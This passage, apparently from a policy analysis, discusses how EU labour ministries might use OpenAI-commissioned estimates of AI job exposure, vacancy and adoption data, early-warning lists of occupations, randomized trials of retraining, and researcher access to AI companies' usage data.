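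The EU already funds retraining through the European Social Fund Plus and the Just Transition Fund. Goodger and colleagues propose that the next long-term EU budget distribute part of its funds according to AI exposure and how prepared each region is. This would be new, but the money would then depend on a rough estimate, and governments would have a reason to dispute the classifications behind it.

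### AI literacy after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act required companies that supply AI systems and organizations that use them to promote AI literacy, the skills and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way. In March 2026, Goodger and colleagues noted that lawmakers might still change this duty as they simplified the act. A ministry should therefore check the text as amended by the Digital Omnibus before relying on employers to provide training.

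Richmond proposes that all workers have basic AI literacy, including those whose employers don't use AI. This would be new even if the original duty had remained unchanged, because that duty didn't require anyone to train unemployed people or workers in such firms. The European Commission's online collection of literacy practices can help a ministry design courses, but it doesn't provide funding for people to attend them.

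Universal AI literacy would also have limited effects on jobs. A course can help a customer service representative use AI well and question its mistakes, but it cannot increase demand for customer service. Richmond's estimates put the occupation under automation pressure because that demand grows too little.

### Trials

Richmond's last principle is to fund pilots and research on what improves earnings, mobility and job quality. The EU has some institutions for this. According to EfVET's *EU ALMPO Launch* (2026), an EU-funded project launched an observatory of active labour market policies, such as training and job-search help, on 10 February 2026. Eurofound is commissioning case studies of how firms use AI and what happens to skills and employment, according to its *Firm-level case studies on the use of AI technologies* (2026). The case studies will help it design a later survey of EU companies.

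Case studies can show how a firm reorganized work, but not whether a retraining programme helped its participants. Trials with a comparison group would show that, and they would be especially useful now because Goodger and colleagues describe the evidence on large public retraining programmes as mixed, with only limited recovery of participants' wages.

### A ministry's first step: national job counts

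A national employment ministry could use Richmond's method without accepting her country figures. It would first need to know which transition group each occupation belongs to. The European report gives only a few examples, so the ministry would have to get the full list from OpenAI or classify the occupations itself.

The ministry could then replace the American proportions inside each broad occupational group with national counts, as Richmond did for Finland. Suppose a group has 100,000 workers, and 30% of them are in occupations with higher automation potential according to the American proportions, but 45% according to national counts. The ministry's estimate would rise from 30,000 people to 45,000.

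The likely mistake for a ministry is to trust very small samples. If a labour survey covers one worker in 200, it will include about 20 people from an occupation with 4,000 workers. That number would usually vary by chance between 11 and 29, so the estimate of the occupation's size could be anywhere from about 2,200 to 5,800 workers. The ministry could combine several years of surveys or use administrative records.

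Categories that are too broad cause a different error. In the survey that Goodger and colleagues used, Malta and Slovenia had only ten occupational groups, while other countries had 34. This made the two countries look unusually well placed, and Goodger and colleagues warn against comparing them with the rest.

### Adding AI use and vacancies

The ministry would next need to know where employers have adopted AI. Several European surveys cover this, but their results seem to contradict each other. Goodger and colleagues cite the two Eurostat figures in the table, the Brussels Times reports the Eurobarometer survey, and the European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) reports the Joint Research Centre's survey.

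| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, 2025 | Companies | Use of AI technologies | 20% |
| Joint Research Centre, 2025 | Workers | Use of AI at work | 30% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | The general population | Use of generative AI tools | 33% |
| Eurobarometer, October 2026 | Small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies | Use of AI or algorithmic management | 42% |

The two company figures do not show that adoption doubled in a year, because the Eurobarometer survey also counts algorithmic management that involves no AI and questioned a different group of companies. To measure growth, a ministry would have to ask the same kind of firm the same question again. None of these averages gives adoption by occupation. Cedefop's 2024 European survey of AI and skills could be a model for a national survey that does.

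A fall in vacancies may be an earlier warning sign than job losses. Goodger and colleagues expect European employers to respond to AI mainly by hiring less, since collective agreements cover many existing employees. Participants in the Brussels workshop that Goodger and Wierzbicka describe put vacancies for junior jobs among the four most important indicators. The others were AI exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in how firms are structured because of AI, and the share of GDP that goes to workers.

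A ministry could wrongly blame AI for every fall in hiring. Suppose junior bookkeeping vacancies drop by 20% during a slowdown, while junior vacancies in similar occupations less exposed to AI drop by 12%. If the two kinds of vacancy would otherwise have fallen at the same rate, AI could explain at most eight percentage points of the drop in bookkeeping vacancies. The ministry should check whether the two moved together in earlier slowdowns.

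### Choosing occupations to watch

The ministry could use these data to draw up a list of occupations to watch. It should not limit the list to the automation group, because the estimates are too rough to separate that group reliably from the reorganization group. It would also help to include some occupations from the growth group, since a fall in their vacancies would be an early sign that cheaper services were not attracting enough customers.

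Most warnings about which occupations AI will shrink may be false, even if the warning system catches most of the occupations that do shrink. Suppose a country tracks 400 occupations and AI will seriously shrink 40 of them within three years. If the system flags 70% of those 40 and 15% of the other 360, it produces 28 correct warnings and 54 false ones, so only about a third are correct.

Requiring a second signal would raise the share of warnings that are correct. If the second indicator were independent and equally accurate, about 20 correct warnings and 8 false ones would remain, so 71% would be right. But the ministry would miss half of the occupations that were going to shrink. In reality the indicators would overlap, so the improvement would be smaller.

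This suggests that a single signal is enough to justify cheap measures, such as asking employers and unions what is happening, but that large programmes should wait for stronger evidence. Workers can also help at this stage. When a company stops replacing clerks who leave, its works council may know months before the change appears in national statistics.

### Matching support to the type of change

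The ministry could start from the American report, in which Richmond gives separate advice for each group, including retraining for workers whose jobs are at higher risk of automation and workload protections where jobs are reorganized.

AI can affect people in the same occupation differently. One office clerk may have been promoted to supervise an AI system while another has lost half her hours. A rule that gave retraining money to all clerks and no one else would waste some of it and exclude an accountant who had just lost his job. The ministry could use the watchlist to decide where to offer advice early, then base larger payments on events such as redundancy notices and reduced hours.

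Policymakers would also have to choose between workers most at risk and workers most likely to benefit from training. Goodger and colleagues would give priority to mid-career workers and to women in white-collar jobs. They find that workers aged 25 to 44 are the most exposed to AI and also the best placed to gain from it. Training this group is therefore promising, but it leaves less money for people with fewer options. They add that the workers who would gain most from new skills are the least likely to take part in training. Courses during paid working hours might reach more of them than vouchers for training in their own time.

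### Finding out whether support works

If a programme has fewer places than applicants, the ministry can allocate the places by lottery and follow both groups. Simply comparing people who took a course with people who did not would often give wrong results, because people who volunteer may be more confident or already have a new job in mind.

The trial has to be large enough. Suppose 60% of applicants would find work within a year without the programme, and the ministry wants to detect a rise to 65%. At the usual standards, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number needed in each group is roughly:

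7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,470

A pilot with 100 participants could easily miss a useful effect. Even a large trial can overstate the programme's benefit if trained workers take jobs that other applicants would have got, because participants then do better while total employment stays the same. Introducing the programme in some regions before others would help the ministry detect this by comparing employment across whole regions.

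### What OpenAI gains

A ministry that asked OpenAI for occupation labels or usage data would be relying on a company with a stake in the ministry's decisions. OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* (2026), published five months before Richmond's report, proposes EU vouchers to help small businesses and non-profits deploy AI. It also proposes an annual training credit for every worker, EU-wide certification of AI skills, more computing infrastructure and a year-long effort to align digital rules.

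OpenAI could profit directly from some of these measures. Companies could spend vouchers on ChatGPT, and workers might use their credits for courses such as OpenAI's certification programmes. In Estonia, OpenAI already supplies an educational version of ChatGPT to about 20,000 students and 3,000 teachers through a government programme. Its European business customers include the bank BBVA, the truck maker Scania and Deutsche Telekom.

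OpenAI's blueprint treats the gap between what AI can do and how people use it as Europe's main AI challenge. Poland, Greece and Italy have relatively few ChatGPT users, but their paying users do demanding work with it, so OpenAI recommends broader access. In the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Malta, many people use it for simpler purposes, so the company recommends deeper use. Both recommendations aim to increase AI use, so a ministry would also need to ask whether a particular use improves the service and who bears the consequences if it fails.

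OpenAI also wants new European laws to "meet a high bar" and address clearly identified gaps. That is a reasonable test of any law, but OpenAI would benefit if lawmakers applied it strictly to rules on AI at work. Unions believe the gaps in the law on algorithmic management already justify legislation.

Richmond's principles overlap with the blueprint on portable skills and training. But she also recommends income support and social dialogue, neither of which would help OpenAI sell software, and she doesn't ask for vouchers or lighter regulation. OpenAI benefits if employers think AI can do a great deal of work, but also if the public doesn't expect mass unemployment, so readers can't tell from the company's interests alone whether her 14% figure is too high or too low.

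The report is open about its method, which counts in its favour. Many objections to its results start from something it discloses, such as the match weights or the lack of a European check against usage data. However, it does not include the prompts used to produce the model's estimates. Outside researchers would need them to check whether another model puts the same jobs in the automation group.

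### Who can see the usage data

Goodger and Wierzbicka argue that only AI providers can collect comprehensive data on how AI is used, and that providers gain when people assume AI is inevitable at work. The companies also hire leading economists and publish their own forecasts and policy advice, as OpenAI did with Richmond's report. Goodger and Wierzbicka want the EU to require AI companies to give researchers access to usage data, so that researchers can compare it with what workers and firms report. Their article came out of a workshop organized by the European Policy Centre and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated economic power.

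Richmond's plan for the AI Observatory contains no such obligation. She lists six kinds of labour-market data for the observatory to connect, none of which is AI companies' records. Yet AI use is the first indicator she suggests when she asks which early indicators best predict changes in an occupation.

OpenAI has published more country data than a ministry could collect by itself, but the company decides what to release. A rule could require all large AI providers to report work-related use by country and activity, including use through employers' accounts, in totals that protect individual users and business secrets. Approved researchers could study more detailed records in a secure facility, as they often do with tax or health data.

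To measure use by occupation, researchers would also need volunteers who agree to link their usage records to a survey about their jobs.
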